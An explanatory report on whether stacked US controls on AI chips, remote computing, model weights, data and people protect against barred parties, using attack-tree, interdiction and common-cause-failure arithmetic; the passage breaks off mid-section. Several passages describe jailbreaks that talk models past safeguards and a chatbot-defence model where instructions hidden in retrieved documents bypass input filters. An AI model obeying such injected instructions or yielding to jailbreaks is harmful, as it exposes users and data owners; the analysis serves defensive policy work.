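# Layered controls on AI chips, model weights, data and people: does stacking them protect, or does one open route defeat them?

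## What are the layers of control on AI, and what is each meant to stop?

Governments, above all the United States, use laws, licences and company practices to try to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from certain states, companies and people. Each kind of control is a layer, and its targets are barred parties. The layers cover the chips that do the computing, the use of those chips over a network, the finished models, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out, and the people who know how to build models. The United States began with chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, has intermittently widened its rules, mainly to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert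 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Supporters of layering reason that an evader must get past every control. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, predicts that chip controls alone will largely fail because adversaries will find a way round any single point of control. It recommends combining three layers: limits on the computing power available for training, limits on the queries that users can run on a finished model, and checks on who reaches top models through the cloud. It argues that getting round all three at once is far harder for an adversary than getting round one or two.

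Critics reply that an evader needs only one gap. On June 12, 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the strongest American models, and the next day the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite that sequence as evidence that denying access cannot keep the United States ahead. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, similarly argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Supporters agree that gaps matter but want to close them. When BIS began requiring licences for rented computing power abroad in November 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, praised the agency for shutting loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the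 CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The idea that stacked controls protect is known as "defence in depth", originally a military term for slowing an attacker through successive defended lines. The US National Security Agency brought the term to computer security, where it means guarding one system with several independent safeguards. The opposing idea, that one open route defeats the rest, is known as the "weakest link". That phrase goes back at least to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1785 that a chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest link. It is hard to tell which idea applies without knowing which controls a given evader would meet, and that depends on what the evader is trying to do.

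### What it takes to build a model and to run one

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a fragment that is on average a little shorter than a word), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

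Training an AI model takes chips, data and skilled people, and it produces the model's weights. The chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. A training run links thousands of them. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Models of that generation took on the order of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The data is text, code and images, and increasingly material written by other models. The people are the researchers and engineers who choose the data, design the model and keep the run from failing partway through.

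Running a finished model needs much less: a copy of the weights, enough chips to hold them, and engineers of ordinary skill. Some rough arithmetic shows the size of the difference. By a common rule of thumb, training costs about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and running costs about two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

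- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Training therefore takes as much computing as producing 30 billion answers. At two bytes per weight, the file is 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two Nvidia H200 chips. The largest models are bigger, but the proportions are similar.

But if 100 million users each ask for ten such answers a day, every 30 days the operator uses as much computing power as the whole training run took. Models that reason at length before they answer, or that work for hours as agents, write far more tokens and reach that point sooner. So a handful of chips can run a model for one user, but running it for a country takes a great many.

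Fine-tuning is a cheap middle course, in which someone trains an existing model a little further for a special purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost at as little as $200. Fine-tuning this way requires the model's weights, which a barred party can lawfully get only if the developer has published them.

### What each layer covers

Most American controls work through export licences. A licence is the government's permission for a seller to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or place. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which in practice nearly always means no. Sending software or technical knowledge abroad counts as an export, just as shipping goods does. The rules also cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a "transfer" between two parties inside one foreign country.

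Cloud computing fits this scheme badly because customers use chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, without taking delivery of any. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power this way fell outside its regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Remote computing therefore needs its own layer of control.

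| Layer | What the control covers | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 | What it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and transfers of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them | BIS | In force; case-by-case review of some sales to China since January 2026 | A barred party building up a large stock of computing power |
| Remote computing | Chips in foreign data centres that rent out computing power to barred companies | BIS, relying on customer checks by sellers and data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 | Use of the chips without purchase |
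| Model weights | Copies of the weights, and access to the finished model | The AI companies; BIS by individual order | No standing licence rule for weights; company safeguards in use | Theft of a model, or dangerous use of it |
| Data and outputs | Bulk personal data on Americans; model answers used to train a rival | The Justice Department for personal data; the AI companies for answers | Data rule in force since April 2025; company terms in use | Exploitation of personal data; copying of a model's abilities |
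| People | Release of controlled know-how to foreign nationals; entry to the country | BIS, visa officers and employers | In force | Know-how leaving with the people who hold it |

The chip rules depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This applies even when the office taking delivery is elsewhere, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Since November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that legally exported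 chips will pass to a buyer or place that is barred from them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries if the seller files reports.

BIS loosened part of this layer in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change made it possible to approve sales of the H200, a chip somewhat less powerful than Nvidia's best. Sellers must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of the volume that goes to American users. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) conclude that the decision left unresolved whether the controls are meant to cap what China can do, slow its advance, or only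 shape the conditions under which it advances.

The newest layer covers remote computing. It is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip rules through data centres in third countries, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) Data centres inside the United States pose a separate problem, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would cover both cases by redefining "export" to include remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for dealing with them together, because limiting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American data centres.

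Model weights have the weakest legal protection of the five. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The rule also capped chip sales to most of the world and set security standards for data centres, a combination CSIS described as a "full-stack" approach. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Only the AI companies' own security and ordinary laws against theft and hacking now protect the weights. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control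 of the weights once they post them.

The government can still act against a particular model by order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order extended to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Froman 2026, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards. By then the administration was setting up a system to review leading models before release. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews, which left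 outsiders unsure which models it covers.

The layer on data and outputs has two controls. The Justice Department bars or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries bulk data on Americans' genomes, health, finances or movements. That rule protects personal information and does not cover the public web text on which developers train most models. The second control is private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation, and can close the accounts of those who do.

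Controls on people begin with visas, which officers can refuse to researchers whose work or affiliations raise security concerns. Once a foreign engineer is in the United States, an employer may need an export licence before sharing controlled technology with them, because the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

### Who the barred parties are, and what they want

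A rival state wants AI for its armed forces and intelligence services. In the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS lists the uses it fears, including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Instead of training a model itself, a state can have its spies steal the weights of someone else's and run the copy on the chips it already has, though those chips limit the scale.

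A company in that state usually wants to train a frontier model (one that matches the best in the world) and sell it to millions of customers. It needs large amounts of computing power every year, so the controls on chips and remote computing affect it directly. It also has more ways to respond than a smuggler, since it can rent computing power, hire experts, distil other companies' models, or buy from domestic chipmakers. American rules mostly treat such companies as extensions of the state. Tang and Tran say one reason is that China's policy of military-civil fusion blurs the line between commercial and military use. The November rule makes one exception based on purpose, letting foreign data centres keep supplying these companies with computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers.

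A criminal group may want only a single dangerous answer, such as working code to break into a bank or a usable method for making a toxin. It doesn't need to train a model or serve customers. It may need only an account with an AI company, if it can talk the model past its safeguards (a jailbreak), or an open-weight model on a rented machine. Licences for bulk chip purchases don't affect a user this small, but the AI company's own controls do: the model's refusals, checks on who opens an account, and monitoring of what customers ask.

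The legal tool in use does not always fit these aims. The Commerce Department said it issued the June order to Anthropic because of a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. A jailbreak works equally well for a criminal of any nationality, but the order, as written, left American citizens free to use both models.

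## When do stacked controls multiply protection, and when does one open route cancel them?

A control can stop a barred party only if it lies on the route that party takes. Security engineers map the possible routes as attack trees. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates the method with a safe. The thief's goal of opening the safe goes at the top, and below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for it to be installed badly. Any one is enough, so Schneier joins them with an "or". An "and" joins steps that only work together. To overhear the combination, for example, a thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

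Controls on steps joined by "and" are sequential barriers, because an evader has to pass all of them on the same route. Branches joined by "or" are alternative routes.

Schneier begins by marking each step as possible or impossible. An "and" is possible only if every step under it is possible, while an "or" is possible if any branch is. In his tree, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination are the only two possible attacks. Even this crude version shows why both sides of the argument over layering have a point. Along one route, a single solid barrier stops the evader however weak the others are, and defence in depth adds barriers in case that one fails. But the defender has to block every route, so the least protected one decides the outcome. The links in Reid's chain correspond to routes, not to the barriers along a route.

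Schneier's second example is PGP, an email encryption program. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but a spy could read their messages far more easily by recording what they typed. Schneier compared doubling the key length to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would protect better.

An attack graph holds similar information but starts from the attacker's position. Each node is a situation, each arrow is one move, and each path from the start to the goal is a complete attack. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) generated such graphs by computer for small office networks. Adding two machines, four kinds of attack and some more weaknesses to their simplest example produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. The number of routes grows quickly once steps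 can combine, so analysts who list them by hand tend to miss some.

### The arithmetic of barriers and routes

The yes-or-no version becomes more useful with chances in place of possibilities. Let *p* be the chance that an evader who reaches a barrier gets through it. With *n* sequential barriers, the evader's chance of passing them all is the product:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Let *q* be the chance that a whole route works. An evader who tries every route fails only if every route fails, so with *m* alternative routes the chance of success is:

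1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ)

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows both effects on one computer network. At first, the network has a database behind a web server. An attacker has a 20% chance of taking over the web server and, from there, a 60% chance of taking over the database, so the chance of reaching the database is 12% (0.2 × 0.6). Singhal and Ou then add the staff's desktop computers to the network. An attacker can now trick an employee into opening a malicious page (80%), take over the desktop (90%) and take over the database from there (60%). That route alone works about 43% of the time, although the web server and database are unchanged. The inputs are rough, since Singhal and Ou converted ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" difficulty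 into 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and left the chance of a careless employee to the user's judgement.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. A guarded route has three barriers, each of which lets 20% of attempts through, so an evader's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If there is also an open route that works half the time, the evader's total chance rises to 1 − 0.992 × 0.5, or 50.4%. If the defender can add one more 20% barrier, the result depends almost entirely on which route it goes on.

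| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Evader's chance |
|---|---|
| Guarded route only, three barriers | 0.8% |
| Guarded route and open route | 50.4% |
| Fourth barrier on the guarded route | 50.1% |
| Extra barrier on the open route | 10.7% |
| Extra barrier that both routes must pass | 10.1% |

The fourth barrier cuts the evader's chance on the guarded route to a fifth, but the total falls by only 0.3 percentage points. A barrier common to both routes that the evader gets past 20% of the time would cut the total from 50.4% to about 10%. With only two routes, putting that barrier on the open one does nearly as well, but the advantage of a common barrier grows with the number of routes. If five routes each work half the time, the evader has a 97% chance of getting through. Adding the barrier to one route lowers that to 94%, while a barrier common to all five lowers it to 19%.

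A barrier shared by several routes should be counted only once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, showed that calculating up an attack tree branch by branch gives wrong results when branches share a step, because the method counts that step twice. Suppose that two routes share a barrier that lets 20% of attempts through and are otherwise open. The evader's chance of success is 20%, but an analyst who gives each route its own copy of the barrier gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. This error is hard to fix for large graphs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard once steps are shared, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

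The product formula also requires each *p* to be the chance that an evader who has passed the earlier barriers will pass this one too. Analysts usually estimate each barrier in isolation, and the product of those estimates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. A forged company registration that satisfies one check may well satisfy the next, and then the true chance of passing both is higher than the product.

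The formula also ignores repeated attempts. If an attempt with a 0.8% chance of success is easy to repeat and each try is independent, 100 attempts have a 55% chance of at least one success. Protection also depends on where an evader must restart after failing. With three barriers, each with a 20% chance of being passed, an evader who returns to the beginning after every failure needs 125 runs on average. One who can keep trying the same barrier needs an average of five tries at each, or 15 in all. Barriers therefore multiply protection best when an evader caught at one of them loses a lot. A smuggler caught by customs loses the shipment and perhaps the whole network of front companies, while a user refused by a chatbot loses a few seconds, unless the developer counts refusals and closes the account.

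### An evader who picks the easiest route

The formula for routes assumes that someone tries each one, which is reasonable for a crowd of smugglers acting separately. A single well-informed evader may try only the most promising route. When Jha and colleagues calculate a network's risk, they assume that an intruder who has a choice makes the best next move, and they use that move's chance of success. In the invented example, this evader takes the open route and succeeds half the time, so the fourth barrier on the guarded route makes no difference.

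Schneier does the same calculation with money. The cost of steps joined by "and" is their sum, and the cost of steps joined by "or" is that of the cheapest one. In his tree for the safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. He then supposes that the owner pays that person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because for that amount the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead. A countermeasure on one route cannot raise an evader's cost above the price of the next-cheapest route.

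Whether stacking multiplies anything depends on what the evader is short of. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues set out how the common measures combine:

| What the evader is short of | Several barriers on one route | Several routes to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Luck (chance of success) | Multiply the chances | Take the highest chance |
| Money | Add the costs | Take the lowest cost |
| Time, with one barrier after another | Add the times | Take the shortest time |
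| Time, with all barriers at once | Take the longest single time | Take the shortest time |
| Skill | Take the hardest single barrier | Take the least demanding route |

Stacked controls multiply protection only when each one has a separate chance of stopping the evader. Delays don't multiply, and a state that needs a year each to smuggle chips, recruit researchers and collect data can do all three at once and finish in one year. Three barriers that require the same skill are no better than one at stopping an evader who has it. Stacking works best against evaders who get few attempts and cannot tell in advance which will work, and much less well against a patient state with money.

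Evaders also differ in which routes they will consider, even when they want the same model. Schneier pointed out that organised criminals will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't try bribery or blackmail. A state intelligence service can routinely plan a theft of model weights. A company that hopes to sell abroad and raise money from foreign investors has more to lose from a proven theft, and may prefer to rent chips in a country where the rules are vague.

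### Five ways to run a frontier model at scale

A Chinese AI company typically wants to run a frontier model for millions of users, and it can reach that goal by at least five routes.

| Route | What the evader has to do | Layers on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Train on smuggled chips | Obtain many chips through intermediaries, assemble data and researchers, train, then serve users on the chips | Chips; people |
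| Train on rented chips | Satisfy a data centre's customer checks, assemble data and researchers, train, then serve users from rented machines | Remote computing; people |
| Steal the weights | Break into a developer's systems or recruit an insider, then find the computing power to run the copy | Model weights; then chips or remote computing |
| Distil | Open accounts, collect a rival model's answers, train on them, then serve users | Account checks and limits on outputs; people; then chips or remote computing |
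| Use the model through proxies | Have an acceptable customer open accounts and pass questions through | Account checks |

In an attack tree, an adversary can gain use of frontier AI *either* through proxies *or* by obtaining both a set of weights *and* enough computing power to run them at scale. The weights can come from training, theft or distillation. The US rule on bulk personal data may be sound for its own purpose, but it blocks none of these routes, because nobody needs Americans' medical or financial records to train a general-purpose model.

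Four of the five routes depend on obtaining computing power. The exception is use through proxies, where the model runs on the developer's own chips. Controls on computing power appeal mainly because they affect so many routes, and they are practical because computing power depends on physical hardware. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the usual argument that computing power can be detected, measured and withheld, and that a handful of firms control chip design, chip manufacture and the equipment used to make chips.

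But a company can obtain computing power by smuggling chips, renting them, or buying licensed H200s or domestic chips. Because these are alternatives, an evader has to get past only one of the controls on chips and remote computing, not both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chip controls stop 90% of attempts to obtain enough computing power by smuggling. If anyone can rent freely, the evader's chance of obtaining it is still 100%. If rental controls stop 80% of attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and this lower figure applies to all four routes that need computing power. On this reasoning, the November 2026 rule on remote access matters more as a way to fix a gap in the chip controls than as an additional layer.

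#### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of controls that together block every route. It is minimal if removing any one control reopens a route. It is the defender's counterpart to a minimal attack, which *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) defines as one that stops working if any of its elements is removed. An evader adds up the costs along each route and picks the cheapest route. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that a defender who wants to stop every attack instead picks the cheapest barrier on each route and adds up the costs across routes. A barrier shared by several routes counts only once toward the total.

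Jha and colleagues first look for a small cut set, which is a set of steps that touches every path to the goal. They then look for the smallest set of security measures that makes those steps impossible. Since an exact answer can take too long to compute, they use a shortcut. They pick the step on the most paths, delete those paths, and repeat until no paths are left.

For the five routes, the shortcut starts with computing power. Blocking access to it closes every route except use through proxies, and blocking the opening of accounts closes that one. These two steps require three controls, because a company can get computing power in two main ways, by obtaining chips or by renting computing remotely. Chip controls and rental controls block those, and account checks block the opening of accounts. All three are needed, because without chip controls the company trains on smuggled chips, without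 rental controls it trains on rented ones, and without account checks it goes through proxies.

The security of model weights is missing from that set because of the words "at scale". A company with a stolen model but no computing power cannot serve a country. But an intelligence service that wants to run a single copy for its own hackers needs only a few chips, and no plausible control on computing power will stop a state from getting them. The developer's own security is then the only barrier on the theft route, so every cut set has to include it. The same controls can therefore protect well against commercial rivals and badly against spies.

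Controls seldom block a step completely, so each control in a real cut set lets some attempts through. The test is still useful because it exposes routes that have no control at all. Its accuracy depends on the list of routes. An analyst who forgets a barrier overstates the danger, while one who forgets a route understates it, possibly by a great deal. The five routes above leave out downloading an open-weight model, which requires computing power but no account or theft. They also leave out training on domestic or licensed chips, which requires no smuggling or rental. Schneier advises showing a finished tree to somebody else and letting them add to it, over several months if necessary.

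A control can also be useful even if it leaves evaders a way through. In the simplest network that Jha and colleagues studied, the intruder could still reach the database after one method of attack was removed, but no longer without setting off an alarm. Similarly, an AI company that closes suspicious accounts may push a distiller towards larger purchases through resellers, which leave invoices and witnesses. This helps only if someone is watching the remaining routes and can act on what they find.

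### Leaks by copy and leaks by quantity

The analysis so far has treated a route as either working or failing. That suits model weights but describes chips poorly, because it treats a barred company that obtains 500 chips the same as one that obtains 50,000.

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain the difference with two terms from economics. Computing power is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and rivalrous, because one user's work on a chip reduces the capacity left for others. Published data and algorithms are neither. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can pass on copies at almost no cost, even after the original is taken offline. Their example of a failed control is the US government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Model weights are also a file,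 and can be copied and passed on in the same way once they are outside the developer's control.

The loss from leaked chips therefore grows with the number that get out, while the loss of a model's weights is complete once a single copy gets out. Suppose, as an invented example, that smugglers send 100 shipments of 1,000 chips each, and each shipment has a 20% chance of arriving. Some will almost certainly arrive, but on average the control stops 80,000 of the 100,000 chips. Now suppose spies make 100 independent attempts to steal a model's weights, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, so the weights are much less well protected than the chip supply, even though each theft attempt is only one-twentieth as likely to succeed as a chip shipment.

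Leaks also differ in whether the owner can undo them. No one can recall a stolen file, but Sastry and colleagues note that an owner who notices hackers using its chips can easily expel them. A data centre can likewise cut off a barred customer halfway through a training run.

#### Controls on a flow

Military planners have a model for leaks by quantity, which treats supply as a flow through a network of roads, ports or dealers, each with a limited capacity. One side tries to get as much as possible through, while the other, with limited means, closes links to minimize that amount. *Deterministic network interdiction* (Wood, 1993) gave this contest a standard mathematical form. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) traces a simpler version to the 1950s, when American analysts asked how to stop rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern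 Europe with the least effort.

Link *k* has capacity *uₖ* and costs *rₖ* to close. The defender sets *xₖ* to 1 if link *k* is closed and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the link with capacity *uₖ*(1 − *xₖ*). The defender chooses closures to make the largest possible flow as small as possible while keeping the total cost Σ *rₖxₖ* within the budget *R*. This problem is workable because, by a 1956 theorem of Ford and Fulkerson, the largest flow through a network equals the capacity of its tightest cut, the set of links with the smallest combined capacity whose removal would separate the source from the destination.

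The smallest capacity along a route limits how many chips get through, so capacities do not multiply as probabilities do. If dealers can divert 60,000 chips a year but their freight agents can move only 30,000, then 30,000 arrive, and stricter checks that hold the dealers to 40,000 do not reduce that number. Protection multiplies only when each control removes a share of whatever passes, as random inspections do. Two inspections that each seize half the chips leave a quarter. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) extended the model to closure attempts that may fail, so the defender minimises the expected flow.

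The capacities of alternative routes add up. Suppose that a barred company gets 30,000 chips a year by sea and 20,000 by air, and rents the use of another 50,000 abroad, for a total of 100,000. Closing the sea route removes 30% of that supply, even though the other two routes stay open. An open route therefore cancels a control on chips only to the extent that it has spare capacity. If foreign data centres can rent out a further 30,000 chips, the company makes up its whole loss and pays only the difference in price. If they are already full, the company remains 30,000 chips short. The same condition applies to middlemen, so if a new front company takes a week to set up, closing the old one barely reduces the flow.

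The gains from enforcement can come in jumps. Let it take one enforcement team to close the sea route, one to close the air route and three to stop the rentals:

| Enforcement teams (illustrative) | Chips still available per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 0 |

The third team achieves nothing, because two teams have already closed both smuggling routes and three can at best stop the rentals instead, which would reduce the flow no further. Royset and Wood designed their method to calculate this kind of schedule for large networks, so that a commander can see what each level of effort achieves. Real controls on AI chips rarely bring a flow to zero, but a new control may likewise show no benefit until another is added.

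The amount of computing power that a barred company needs also changes over time. Chatham House argues that developers now improve their models partly by making the software more efficient, and that this weakens controls on hardware. Greater efficiency lowers the amount a barred company needs. If smuggled chips supply a fifth of the computing power for a training run, they supply two-fifths once better methods halve the requirement, even if smuggling has not grown. But companies with more chips can use the better methods too, so efficiency helps barred companies reach a fixed level of ability but does not by itself help them catch up with rivals that are also improving.

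Most routes to a frontier model combine both kinds of leak. On the theft route, the thief copies the weights all at once, but how many customers it can then serve depends on how many chips it has. One theft can therefore defeat the developer's security completely, while the controls on computing power behind it weaken gradually. This is a second reason, besides their use against several routes, to keep those controls even where theft seems likely, though it applies only to evaders who need to operate at scale.

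### Does anyone have to get round all three of Chatham House's layers?

Chatham House's claim for combining limits on training, limits on queries and cloud checks is clearly right about a party that has to get round all three. The five routes show how often a party has to do that. In the table, "frontier systems" is interpreted broadly to include rented machines as well as finished models.

| Route | Limits on computing for training | Limits on queries | Cloud checks |
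|---|---|---|---|
| Train on smuggled chips | Yes | No | No |
| Train on rented chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steal the weights | No | No | Only if the thief rents machines |
| Distil | Yes, if the training run is large enough | Yes | Yes |
| Use the model through proxies | No | Yes | Yes |

Only distillation has to get past all three layers. If each layer independently lets through 20% of attempts (an invented figure), a distiller has a 0.8% chance of success. A company that trains on rented chips or works through proxies has to get past two layers, which gives it a 4% chance. One that trains on smuggled chips has to get past only one, which gives it a 20% chance. A thief who runs the stolen model on chips already in hand faces none of the three layers, only the developer's own security. An evader who can choose among these routes would never attempt the combination that Chatham House describes.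 The claim holds where all three layers lie on the same route, or where an evader cannot use the other routes, as might be true of a small company without smugglers or spies.

A model of chatbot security gives the same result in a setting where engineers stack defences on purpose. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider an assistant with three defences: the model's own refusals, a filter on what users type and a filter on what the model answers. They give each defence an illustrative success rate. When a user types a malicious instruction directly, 40% of attempts get past the refusals alone, and only 6% get past all three defences. When the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant later looks up, the filter on typed text never examines it, and adding that filter lowers the share of attacks that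 succeed only from 80% to 76%. When a user simply asks for a file they have no right to see, every attempt gets past all three defences, and only an access check on the file itself stops it. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that layers compound only where each can detect the attack, and that some attacks meet just one control.

Chatham House could defend its three layers on other grounds. It does not want to abolish export controls, which it calls a key tool, so a smuggler would still face those too. Layers on different routes also complement one another, even though they do not multiply. If three routes are wide open, an evader is certain to succeed. Adding to each route a barrier that lets through 20% of attempts cuts the chance of success to 20% for an evader who can try only one route, and to 49% for one who tries all three. But the same three barriers on a single route, with no other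 way round, would let through only 0.8%. A government that expects the protection of stacked barriers but has built separate ones will therefore underestimate an evader's chance of success by a factor of between 25 and 60.

The recommendation depends on countries acting together, and the arithmetic supports that condition more firmly than it supports the claim about stacking. Chatham House warns that if countries act alone, each layer becomes a national regime, and that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between jurisdictions. Each country that hosts data centres is another route to the same computing power. If ten countries check cloud customers, and a barred company has a 20% chance of slipping through in each, it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of getting in somewhere. If an eleventh country has ample data centres and no checks, the company is certain to get in.

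## How much protection is lost when layers fail together?

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model shows why stacked protections help less when their failures are linked. Each protection is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only where the holes in every slice line up. A few slices block almost everything if the holes fall at random, but extra slices add no protection if one cause made all the holes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion tries if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

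### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plants depend on spare pumps, valves and generators, so their engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several of these at once, such as a flood or a mistake repeated in every maintenance job. In the beta-factor model, the simplest way to allow for it, a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component together, and the rest occur separately. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all fail is approximately:

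βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If four layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures instead come from causes that defeat all four at once (β = 0.1), those common causes alone contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the separate failures add 0.09⁴, or less than 0.01%. The four layers then fail together about 1 time in 100, so they protect only as well as two independent layers.

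| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

The term βp does not depend on the number of layers, so adding layers cannot bring the chance of total failure below it. With four layers and β = 0.1, adding a fifth lowers that chance by less than 1%, while halving β cuts it almost in half. A β of 0.001 is enough to double the 1-in-10,000 figure.

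The model is crude because many shared causes disable only two of four layers. American nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed versions, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The alpha-factor model uses past failures in a group of similar components to estimate what share disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For one class of motor-driven pumps installed in pairs, about 1% of failures disable both pumps. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, the share is about 3.5%.

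Even in this industry, new estimates are getting harder to make because common-cause events have become rarer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 but only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Controls on AI have no comparable record of failures, so any value of β for them is a guess. The formula can still show how small β would have to be before the product could be trusted.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

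Layers can fail together even when the people who build them never meet. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost long limited the method to a few safety-critical systems, but cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

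The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

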